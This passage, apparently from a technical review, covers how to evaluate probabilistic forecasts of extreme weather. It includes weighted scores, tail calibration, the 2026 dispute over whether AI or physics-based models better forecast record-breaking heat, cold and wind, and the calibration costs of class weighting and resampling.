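When the outcome is 43 °C, the Brier score is close to perfect because the forecast made a record likely. The threshold-weighted CRPS is large because the forecast gave only a 2% chance of 43 °C or more, so it understated how far the temperature would exceed the record. When the outcome is 38 °C, the weighted score penalises the false alarm. It is 0.60 for any outcome at or below 40 °C, whereas the ordinary CRPS also counts the error between 38 and 40 °C.

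The weighted score has to penalise overprediction as well as underprediction, or forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating. Four forecasts illustrate this for a day when the temperature has a one in ten chance of reaching 43 °C and will otherwise reach 38 °C. The first three are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Forecast | Score at 43 °C | Score at 38 °C | Average score |
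|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 38 °C | 2.98 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Mean 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Mean 43 °C | 0.23 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| 10% chance of 43 °C, 90% chance of 38 °C | 2.43 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

On the hot days alone, the constant 43 °C forecast scores best by a wide margin. Over all days it is by far the worst, and the honest forecast is the best. Simulations by Lerch and colleagues show the same reversal. Their "extremist" forecaster beat the perfect forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes, but with a threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases it scored 0.575, much worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.018.

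The weighted score is less effective at detecting a forecaster who ignores the danger. In the same simulation, the forecaster who always gave the long-term distribution scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecaster. Lerch and colleagues also found that tests based on weighted scores were often no better at identifying the correct forecast than tests based on unweighted scores. It makes sense to report the ordinary CRPS alongside the weighted one, because the ordinary CRPS also covers outcomes below the threshold.

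For an ensemble, the score is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, after raising any member or outcome below 40 °C to 40 °C. Members of 39, 41 and 42 °C become 40, 41 and 42. If the outcome is 43 °C, the average distance to it is 2 and the average distance between pairs is 1.33, so the score is 1.33. If the outcome is 38 °C, it becomes 40 and the score is 0.33. Pairing each member only with other members makes ensembles of different sizes comparable.

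Testers can also split the average score into the part from cases where the event happened and the part from all other cases. A model may improve its weighted score mainly by giving less probability to records being broken when they aren't. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model is better at forecasting the records that are broken.

### Reliability diagrams

Forecast probabilities are reliable if events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability, and reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal.

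| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Both points lie above the diagonal, so the model underpredicts floods. This grouping is by forecast, so selection cannot explain the shortfall.

Real models give many different probabilities, so the tester has to group them, and the choice of groups can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams. They propose using the data to choose the bins. Their method sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher forecasts has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

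The same method divides the Brier score into three parts:

score = miscalibration - discrimination + uncertainty

The flood model's Brier score is 0.0629. Replacing its forecasts of 2% and 20% with the observed frequencies of 4% and 40% would reduce the score to 0.0586, so miscalibration accounts for 0.0044. Always forecasting the base rate of 7.6% would score 0.0702, which is called the uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the model separates dangerous days from safe ones, and equals the difference between 0.0702 and 0.0586, or 0.0117. Both differences are calculated from unrounded scores. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration, but improving discrimination requires better information or a better model.

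*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to the CRPS of rainfall forecasts for Africa, and compares models by the score they would have after recalibration. This makes it fair to compare a single-number forecast with an ensemble. Fitting and scoring the recalibration on the same days would make a model look better than it is, so Nath and colleagues fitted it and scored it on separate blocks of time.

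Two further checks apply to ensembles. First, the standard deviation of the members should about equal the typical error of their average. If it is smaller, the ensemble is overconfident. Second, the outcome should exceed every member of an ideal 50-member ensemble in one case out of 51, or about 2%. This benchmark applies only to all cases taken together, because outcomes that turned out extreme exceed even an ideal ensemble more often.

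### Tail calibration and the occurrence ratio

Forecast probabilities can be reliable overall but wrong for extreme events, because ordinary days outnumber extreme ones. Tail calibration means that forecast probabilities agree with the observed frequency and size of extreme events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two conditions.

The occurrence condition is that events above a high threshold happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. The severity condition concerns how far outcomes go beyond the threshold once they have crossed it. For each crossing, the tester finds the outcome's position within the part of the forecast above the threshold:

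position = [F(outcome) - F(threshold)] ÷ [1 - F(threshold)]

In the temperature example, an outcome of 43 °C has a position of 0.97, near the top of the forecast range. Over many crossings, the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecasts understate severity.

A forecaster can pass the test for occurrence and fail the test for severity, or the reverse. A forecaster that halves every flood probability but describes the sizes of floods correctly fails only on occurrence. One whose probabilities are right on average but high on the wrong days can pass on occurrence and fail on severity, because the biggest floods happen on days when the forecast allowed only for small ones.

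Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They adjusted the ECMWF ensemble once with a logistic distribution and once with a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better and looked reliable overall, but it gave too little probability to very heavy rain. The other version was much better calibrated in the tail, though at 10 mm and 15 mm it still deviated somewhat on one of the two conditions. The tests treat all the forecasts as independent, although neighbouring stations share storms, so they overstate the evidence against every method.

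A better average score doesn't guarantee better probabilities for extremes. Allen and colleagues extend an earlier proof that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the true forecast's. Using several scores together doesn't remove the problem.

Their formal definition describes what happens as the threshold rises towards the most extreme possible value. But a flood manager usually cares about one river level, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) applies the two conditions at a fixed threshold. A forecaster that passes at that threshold isn't guaranteed to be calibrated at others. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) extends the conditions to any range of outcomes, such as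 negative electricity prices.

For probability forecasts, the occurrence ratio is the average forecast probability divided by the observed frequency. In the flood example, the forecast probabilities add up to 18 + 20 = 38 expected floods, but 76 occurred, so the ratio is 0.5. An ideal probability forecast has a ratio of 1, unlike an ideal conditional mean.

Published papers differ in which quantity they divide by the other to get the ratio. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast by observed, so a value below 1 means too few forecasts. Wessel and colleagues and Allen and colleagues divide observed by forecast, so too few forecasts give a value above 1. For example, Wessel and colleagues report 1.48 for one physics-based ensemble's forecasts of record heat, which would be 0.68 under Van Velthoven and colleagues' definition. A reader who confused the two definitions would wrongly conclude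 that the ensemble forecast records too often.

A forecaster can also have a ratio of 1 because its errors cancel out. If an event happens on 2% of days, a forecaster that gives it a 2% chance every day has a ratio of 1, but its forecasts don't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. A model that overpredicts floods in one region and underpredicts them in another can have the same ratio.

### Counting events instead of grid cells

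The number of extreme cases can overstate the number of separate events. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 5,129 land cases in 2022 in which heat broke the historical record, where a case is one grid cell at one time. Only 28 of these exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Neighbouring cells and successive times can belong to the same heatwave, so those 28 cases could come from a handful of events.

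Whether a tester counts grid cells or storms affects how confident they can be in the measured hit rate. Suppose a model correctly forecast four of five storms, each covering 20 grid cells. Treating the cells as independent gives 80 hits in 100 and a 95% interval of about 71% to 87% for the true hit rate, while treating each storm as one event gives an interval of about 28% to 99%.

Testers should therefore join extreme cells that touch, or that follow each other within a few days, and report the number of separate events. They can then estimate the uncertainty with a block bootstrap:

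1. Divide the test record into whole storms, or into blocks of consecutive days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Recalculate the score on the new record, using the same blocks for every model under comparison.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Wessel and colleagues used a bootstrap with five-day blocks and 2,000 repeats, and found that blocks of one and ten days gave the same conclusions. Five-day blocks suit passing weather systems. Droughts last for months, so a drought test needs blocks of a season or a year, and a six-year test period contains only a handful of blocks that long. The bootstrap only resamples events already in the record, so its intervals are unreliable when the record has only a few severe events.

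Comparing many models, thresholds and lead times also makes false positives more likely. Wessel and colleagues ran 420 tests against the physics-based ensemble. About 21 of them would have looked significant at the 5% level by chance if every pair had been equally good, so they adjusted the results for the number of tests.

Training also introduces randomness, which resampling the weather doesn't capture. Otero and colleagues trained each of their soil moisture networks with five seeds. SMCast's average error, in standardized units, was 0.1696, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 between seeds. A recurrent network trained on the same data averaged 0.2402, with a standard deviation of 0.0266, about 33 times as large. One training run would have been enough to judge SMCast but not the recurrent network, and it took several runs to find that out. The hit and false alarm counts also need repeating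 across seeds, since two runs with similar average errors can detect different numbers of severe events.

### Errors in the record of what happened

Errors in the record used to check a forecast can make the forecast look wrong. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its high-resolution forecasts. With the same historical thresholds, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 and the ECMWF analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both.

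Errors in the observational record can make a perfect forecaster score poorly. Suppose 100 extreme days occur in 10,000, and the record misses 50 of them and wrongly includes 50 others. Scored against that record, a forecaster who names exactly the right 100 days gets a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm ratio of 50%. A record that understates extremes can also hide underprediction, as ERA5 does with hurricane winds.

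Some of the disagreement comes from setting thresholds with one dataset and judging outcomes with another. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that over tropical land the hottest temperatures of each month were about one standard deviation cooler in the ECMWF analysis than in ERA5. The same weather is therefore less likely to reach an ERA5 threshold when the outcome is taken from the ECMWF analysis.

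The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole test with a second observational record. Nath and colleagues checked African rainfall forecasts against three satellite and rain gauge datasets because none is clearly correct. They kept the three sets of results separate and treated disagreement between them as a measure of observational uncertainty. Van Velthoven and colleagues independently varied the record used to identify extreme cases and the record used to measure errors. This shows whether a change in the results comes from different events or from different measurements of the same events.

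Weather stations give a more independent check, although both ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis use their data. Wessel and colleagues matched 5,778 stations with the nearest land grid cell within 30 km and defined records from each station's history. A station measures one point and a grid cell represents an average over an area, so even a perfect grid forecast would miss some station records.

A tester can also adjust the Brier score for errors in the record, using estimates of how often it misses real events and how often it includes false ones. The basic correction assumes that, given what really happened, errors in the forecast and the record are unrelated. That is doubtful for a model trained on the same dataset used to evaluate it, so Wessel and colleagues used a version in which the record's error rates depend on the forecast. This version still requires an assumption about which dataset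 is closer to the truth, so they ran it under both assumptions.

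## The dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in April, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, that leading AI weather models forecast record-breaking weather less accurately than a physics-based model. In October, two groups replied that the test was unsuitable and that ensembles of AI forecasts beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat. The groups disagree about which forecasts to compare, which cases to test them on, and which estimate of the actual weather to score them against.

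### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues defined a record as any value after 2017 that was hotter, colder or windier than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month, leaving out Antarctica. Most of the models they tested were trained on those years. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, each for one grid cell at one time.

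The study compared three AI models that each issue a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all cases, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and by most at short ones. The ranking was the same in 2018 and when the comparison included only the largest record of each month at each place.

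The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast roughly as many as occurred. Two days ahead, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. The error of HRES hardly changed with the margin for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI models have an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physics-based models do not have. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang said, "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI."

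Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the ECMWF analysis it starts from. Using different reference data in this way is common practice because a model tends to reproduce the quirks of the data it was trained on or starts from. The researchers then repeated the comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring every model against the ECMWF analysis, and HRES still performed better. GraphCast's developers had tuned its operational version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, so it had an advantage in this comparison.

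### The test on forecast records

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing cases by their outcome favours forecasters that exaggerate, so they added a test that chooses cases by forecast. They kept every case in which the operational GraphCast and HRES both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller error.

That test avoids selection by outcome, but it compares how accurately the models predict a record's size only when both forecast a record. It leaves out every record that HRES forecast and GraphCast missed, although missed records are the main complaint against the AI models. It also leaves out false alarms from only one model.

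Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records taken from 1979 to 2019. Two days ahead, HRES forecast a heat record in 5,489 cases and GraphCast in 3,888, but both did so in only 1,716, so comparing them on shared cases leaves out most of each model's record forecasts. On the shared cases, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C for HRES), while HRES had the smaller error against the ECMWF analysis (0.90 °C versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

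A fuller comparison counts all of a model's record forecasts, right and wrong. HRES missed far fewer heat records than GraphCast but raised more false alarms. Against ERA5, GraphCast predicted 34% of heat records, and 74% of its record forecasts were correct. Against its own analysis, HRES predicted 68% of the records, and 44% of its record forecasts were correct.

### An average against a single simulation

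Two October papers, by Wessel and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues, make the same two objections. First, the AI forecasts are close to a conditional mean, whereas HRES is a single simulation. Second, selecting cases where a record was observed makes even an ideal mean forecast look too mild.

Both objections are correct, but they don't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose the record at some place is 41 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C. The conditional mean is 40 °C. A single simulation that draws fairly from the three outcomes produces each one a third of the time.

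| | Conditional mean | Single simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a record forecast | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Average forecast on days that reach 42 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C |
| Root-mean-square error on days that reach 42 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.6 °C |

The single simulation forecasts records as often as they happen, which explains the gap in the counts. On record-breaking days, however, it is too low by the same 2 °C on average, because it cannot predict which days those will be. Its typical error is also larger. An HRES that differed from the AI models only in being a single simulation would therefore do no better than they do on observed records, and like them it would fall further short as the margin over the old record grew.

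HRES did better, so it had some other advantage. It may have had more information about the weather ahead, or it may have shared errors with the analysis used to score it. The AI models may have smoothed their forecasts more than the uncertainty justified, or they may have had trouble predicting values beyond their training data. The April study can't separate these explanations, and it did not compare the growth in error with that of an ideal forecaster.

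A comparison of two ECMWF forecasts that use the same physics shows that such a gap can arise without any limit on extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble in more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, and that its error on records was much smaller than that of the average. They attribute the gap to HRES being a single simulation, but a simulation drawn from the same distribution as the ensemble members would be above their average only about half the time. A more likely explanation is that the ensemble ran too cool. A standard statistical correction, fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the ensemble average's error on records from 2.8–4.1 °C to about 1.4–2.9 °C, depending on lead time.

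### Two versions of what happened

Van Velthoven and colleagues also separated the choice of data used to identify records from the choice of data used to measure errors. Every row of the table uses the same 2020 records, identified from ERA5, and only the data used to measure the errors change. The values are root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind.

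| Records in ERA5 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against ECMWF analysis | GraphCast against ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, which model is more accurate depends on the measurement used, and the ranking reverses for Pangu-Weather and FuXi too. It also reverses over all cases, records or not, which suggests that much of the temperature dispute is about differences between two reconstructions of the weather. When each model is scored on its own version of the records, as in the April study, HRES still has a lower error on heat than GraphCast, at 1.16 against 1.42.

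For wind, by contrast, HRES had the smallest error on observed records under every combination of data, including at lead times of five and ten days. This is the most robust part of the April result. But when ERA5 supplied the records, FuXi scored slightly better than HRES at forecasting whether a wind record would occur, because it raised fewer false alarms.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much information a forecast carries about the risk of a record, even if the forecast value is too mild. They replaced each forecast with the range of outcomes that had followed similar forecasts, requiring only that higher forecasts lead to higher ranges. They then scored the part of each range beyond the record with the threshold-weighted CRPS. For 2020 forecasts evaluated against ERA5, GraphCast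 beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. A GraphCast forecast below the record could thus still be a useful warning to someone who knew what usually followed such forecasts.

Biegert and colleagues fitted the ranges on the same year they scored, so the method shows how useful a forecast could be. If the ranges were fitted on earlier years, they would contain only values that had already occurred and would give a new record no chance, whichever model supplied the forecast.

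Biegert and colleagues also summarise a follow-up they did with a Z. Zhang, apparently the lead author of the April study. It covers the records of 2022, starting HRES and three AI models from the same analysis and scoring them against it. Scoring forecasts only on observed records favours HRES. After recalibration, HRES is best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. Most of the AI models' error comes from misses, while most of HRES's comes from false alarms. The differences in ranking come mainly from miscalibration, which a correction can reduce, and much less from the ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones.

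### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Developers train newer AI models to produce ensembles, so the models can be compared with a physics-based ensemble on equal terms. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble beyond their training data, because they learn from the same reanalysis. Wessel and colleagues tested this with forecasts of 2022 land temperatures, made 12 hours to five days ahead.

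They compared two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherNext 2 (the FGN model) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble, both as issued and after the statistical correction. All the forecasts started from ECMWF analyses, which also served as the truth. A record was a value above the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

On 19 July 2022 London broke its temperature record by a wide margin. The physics ensemble converged on a temperature that was too low, and all its members were below the observed value in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. A single case is weak evidence, but results for the whole year support the same conclusion.

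| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Occurrence ratio for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, as issued | 39% to 45% | baseline | 0.68 |
| Physics, corrected | 9% to 16% | 14% | 1.39 |
| WeatherGen | 11% to 21% | 21% | about 1.05 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9% to 17% | 24% | about 1.03 |

The first column counts only records that occurred, so an ensemble can score well on it by forecasting records too often. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast about 39% too many and improved the Brier score much less. The case for the AI ensembles therefore depends on the other two columns, which also count the days without a record.

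WeatherNext 2 improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 22% to 24% at every threshold from the 90th percentile up to records. Both AI ensembles were well calibrated for the size of extremes. The gains were smallest in Africa and the southern mid-latitudes. WeatherGen's advantage on records shrank to 1% or 2% in the southern mid-latitudes and Australia.

Scoring against ERA5 instead of the ECMWF analysis removed much of the AI ensembles' lead over the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen then did better than it on records at noon UTC and worse at midnight. Wessel and colleagues attribute most of the loss to records that exist only in the ECMWF analysis. The AI ensembles had given these records high probabilities, which count as hits against the analysis and as false alarms against ERA5. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat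 the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5.

Testing forecasts against weather station measurements avoids the circularity. In this test, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. About half of the records at stations exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. These results are the best evidence that the AI advantage is real, though it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

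### Cold, wind and wide margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two, five, seven and ten days ahead on a 1.5-degree grid. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 and also verified their main results against ERA5. Besides WeatherNext 2, they tested ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They also raised the threshold above the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. The table gives the range of improvements in the threshold-weighted CRPS over the physics ensemble.

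| Event | Days ahead | At the record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat | 10 | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold | 2 | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

Results for wind were mixed. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble by 16% to 19% for winds at the record, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In forecasts ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse, by about 5%. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics ensemble throughout.

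The AI ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble in forecasting heat grows as the threshold becomes more extreme, but this is limited evidence against a ceiling on AI forecasts. The most extreme threshold in the table has only 28 cases. The physics ensemble also overestimated the probability of such heat by a factor of more than eight, so the AI ensembles could win by a wide margin just by raising fewer false alarms.

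Much of the improvement came from days without a record. At the record threshold, two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from cases in which no record was set, while its score on the records that were set barely changed. For the other three AI ensembles, that share was 54% to 58%. On these data, WeatherNext 2 therefore did not forecast actual heat records noticeably better, although readers will probably assume it did when they hear that it is 21% better on record heat.

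Wessel and colleagues found that the same model, WeatherNext 2, missed far fewer of the same year's records. The most likely reason is that the two studies judged forecasts against different data. Google DeepMind tuned WeatherNext 2 on ECMWF analyses, which Wessel and colleagues also used to check the forecasts, while Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the ECMWF analysis, WeatherNext 2's overall temperature score two days ahead was 31% better than the physics ensemble's, while the scores of the three AI ensembles trained on ERA5 were 43% to 61% worse. Those three also generally lost their lead at the heat record, though they mostly regained it for temperatures further above the record.

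For extreme cold, the gains come from better forecasts of the events themselves. In the 203 cases that beat the record by two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2 had an average tail score of 0.38 °C two days ahead, about half that of the physics ensemble (0.74 °C). All four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble in those cases.

### Too few records or too many

The October papers seem to contradict each other about the physics ensemble. Its occurrence ratio for record heat is 0.68 in one paper, meaning it forecast such heat too rarely, and 8.31 at the deepest heat threshold in the other, meaning it forecast it far too often. Several differences in method account for the discrepancy.

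How far an event exceeds the record matters most. The first figure covers all records, while the second covers only heat two standard deviations beyond them. Such heat occurred in only 28 of about 4.8 million combinations of place and time, so even an average forecast probability of 0.005% was eight times too high. Small mismatches between a model and ERA5 can produce an error of that size. In a place where the temperature of the month's hottest day hardly varies from year to year, a model that runs slightly warmer than ERA5 will often cross a threshold set from ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch explains part of the AI ensembles' growing advantage.

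The grids also differ. Wessel and colleagues used 0.25-degree cells, 36 of which fit into one 1.5-degree cell. On the fine grid, the ECMWF analysis shows many extra records along coasts and mountains. The 2022 ensemble ran on a coarser grid than the analysis and probably missed some of these records. Averaging over larger cells smooths out most of the coastal and mountain detail.

Using ERA5 instead of the ECMWF analysis as the truth raises the ratio on the fine grid and lowers it on the coarse grid. On the fine grid, the analysis has 28% more heat records than ERA5, so the ratio of 0.68 would be roughly 0.86 against ERA5. On the coarse grid, the analysis has fewer cases, with 21 at the deepest threshold compared with 28 in ERA5, so the ratio of 8.31 would rise to about 11 against the analysis. The choice of truth therefore can't reconcile the two papers by itself.

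The hour of the day also affects the results. Wessel and colleagues compared each temperature with the record for the same hour, so an unusually warm night can count as a record. A three-day forecast issued at midnight UTC predicts nighttime temperatures over about 64% of the land, and the physics ensemble was much better calibrated by day. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared temperatures with the highest value at either midnight or noon UTC, which mostly restricts heat records to the daytime. The same ensemble can therefore forecast too few ordinary records, particularly at night, and too many extraordinary ones.

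### How far each case reaches

Zhang and colleagues showed that a user who reads a single number from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi will miss more records than a user of HRES. Messori and colleagues describe a study by Olivetti and colleagues that compared the economic value of HRES and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, for extreme temperature and wind. HRES was worth more where protection is cheap compared with the loss, because it catches more events, while AIFS was worth more where protection is expensive, because it raises fewer false alarms. Acting on a flood or storm warning is often cheap compared with the loss, so the missed records matter in practice.

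The case that training data sets a ceiling on forecasts is much weaker. Such a limit should be the same at every lead time, but the number of records that FuXi forecast fell steeply with lead time, from 4,616 heat records at two days to 1,158 at ten, and from 694 cold records to 19. This is the pattern expected when a model's forecasts move towards the average as uncertainty grows. GraphCast also forecast thousands of records two days ahead, so there is no hard limit at the local record.

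The October papers showed that AI ensembles do not share the failure on record heat in 2022, and Van Velthoven and colleagues extend this result to cold. Neither group developed the models it tested. These results are weaker evidence about extrapolation than the word "record" implies, because the records are local and a global model may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had also trained on data up to 2021, while Wessel and colleagues define records using data that stop at 2017. Some of those records may therefore have been milder than heat at the same place in the model's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by including the years to 2021. The retraining of FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones is still the most direct evidence that an AI model can fail on a kind of event absent from its training data,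 and nothing in the 2022 results contradicts it.

Messori and colleagues favour physics-based models for forecasting record-breaking weather. However, they considered only peer-reviewed studies, which excluded the October papers, and they note that almost all tests on records used models that forecast an average. Their conclusion holds for single-number forecasts of strong wind. Judging by the station results, an AI ensemble is now the better choice for heat. For wind, the choice depends on the model and the lead time. Neither October paper tested record rainfall.

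## Ways to correct underprediction and what each costs

Developers have several ways to make a model forecast severe events more often. Almost all of them produce more false alarms, and some make the model's probabilities wrong. Which one is worth its drawbacks depends on why the model underpredicts.

### Weighting the rare class

In the earlier example, strong evidence raised the probability of exceptional drought from 2% to only 17%, so a classification model would not forecast it. Many developers respond by weighting errors on the rare category more heavily in training. *A Space-Time Transformer for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2025), for instance, weights each rainfall class by the inverse of its frequency. Under that rule, each case of exceptional drought counts 49 times as much as any other case (98% ÷ 2%).

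The model then learns as though exceptional drought made up half of the record. The weight multiplies the odds by 49, so a 17% chance (odds of 10 to 49) becomes a forecast probability of 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

| True chance of exceptional drought | Probability from the weighted model |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 17% | 91% |

The weighted model forecasts exceptional drought whenever the true chance exceeds 2%, so it catches many more droughts but also raises many more false alarms. Its probabilities are also too high to take at face value. The rancher who should buy feed at a 10% chance of drought would now buy it at a true chance of 0.23%, spending $10,000 to avoid an average loss of about $230. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) also discusses how a network trained with a weighted loss no longer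 outputs true probabilities.

Resampling changes the mix of training cases instead of their weights. Oversampling repeats rare cases, and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE, a popular method, creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compares these methods on five public datasets with two kinds of tree model.

| Training method | Calibration error | F1 |
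|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.546 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.511 |

Undersampling had the best F1 but by far the worst probabilities, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose it. Class weights harmed the probabilities much less than the drought calculation implies, probably because the rare class made up 24% to 35% of cases in four of the five datasets, which calls for weights of only two or three. In the fifth dataset, where the rare class made up 1.4% of cases, undersampling left about 50 training cases and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395.

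Recalibrating the SMOTE models on data held back from training repaired them, but Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE contributed anything. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the damage from resampling.

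Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten medical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Resampling did not systematically improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and the typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, undersampling raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the score of about 0.04 from forecasting 4% for everyone. The one exception was that undersampling improved the ranking of intensive-care patients by their risk of low blood sugar, though it made the Brier score about seven times worse.

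### Lowering the threshold instead

A user can get the effect of weighting without retraining the model by lowering the probability threshold for calling an event. Calling a drought at 50% on the weighted model is equivalent to calling it at 2% on the unweighted one. In general, a weight of w corresponds to a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + w). The probabilities stay at 17%, and each user can choose a threshold according to how they weigh missed events against false alarms, whereas a weighted model builds one threshold into everybody's forecasts. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, reaches the same conclusion. It also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a measure of calibration, which may explain why resampling is still well regarded.

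Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) forecasts ice on South Korean expressways from roadside sensors at 121 stations.

| Forecast six hours ahead | Icing events caught | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside sensors, higher threshold | 70% | 2.14 |
| Roadside sensors, lower threshold | 80% | 3.57 |
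| Sensors plus weather in the surrounding area | 80% | 1.17 |

Lowering the threshold to catch another tenth of the icing events raised false alarms by two-thirds. Adding data on the surrounding weather cut false alarms by two-thirds at the same hit rate, but the typical warning came 43 minutes later. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the added data included weather analyses for the moment of the forecast. In a separate test of how well the data distinguished icing from other times, the gain shrank when Yi and Seo used analyses from an hour or more earlier.

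False alarm rates also differ from place to place. At a second set of 127 stations, on roads where ice is about twice as common, the sensor model raised 6.32 false alarms per station per day at a hit rate of 80%.

### Stretching the forecasts

A forecaster can also multiply every forecast by a constant so that the forecasts vary as much as the observations. Stretching corrects a model that compresses its forecasts too much, such as the hypothetical drought model, but it should stop when the ratio of forecast spread to observed spread equals the correlation between forecasts and observations. Stretching an ideal forecast makes it worse.

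The ideal forecaster of the drought index with an r² of 0.6 makes forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.77. The index falls to -2 or below in about 227 of 10,000 weeks.

| Treatment of the forecasts | Mean squared error | Warnings of extreme drought | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 49 | 31 | 18 |
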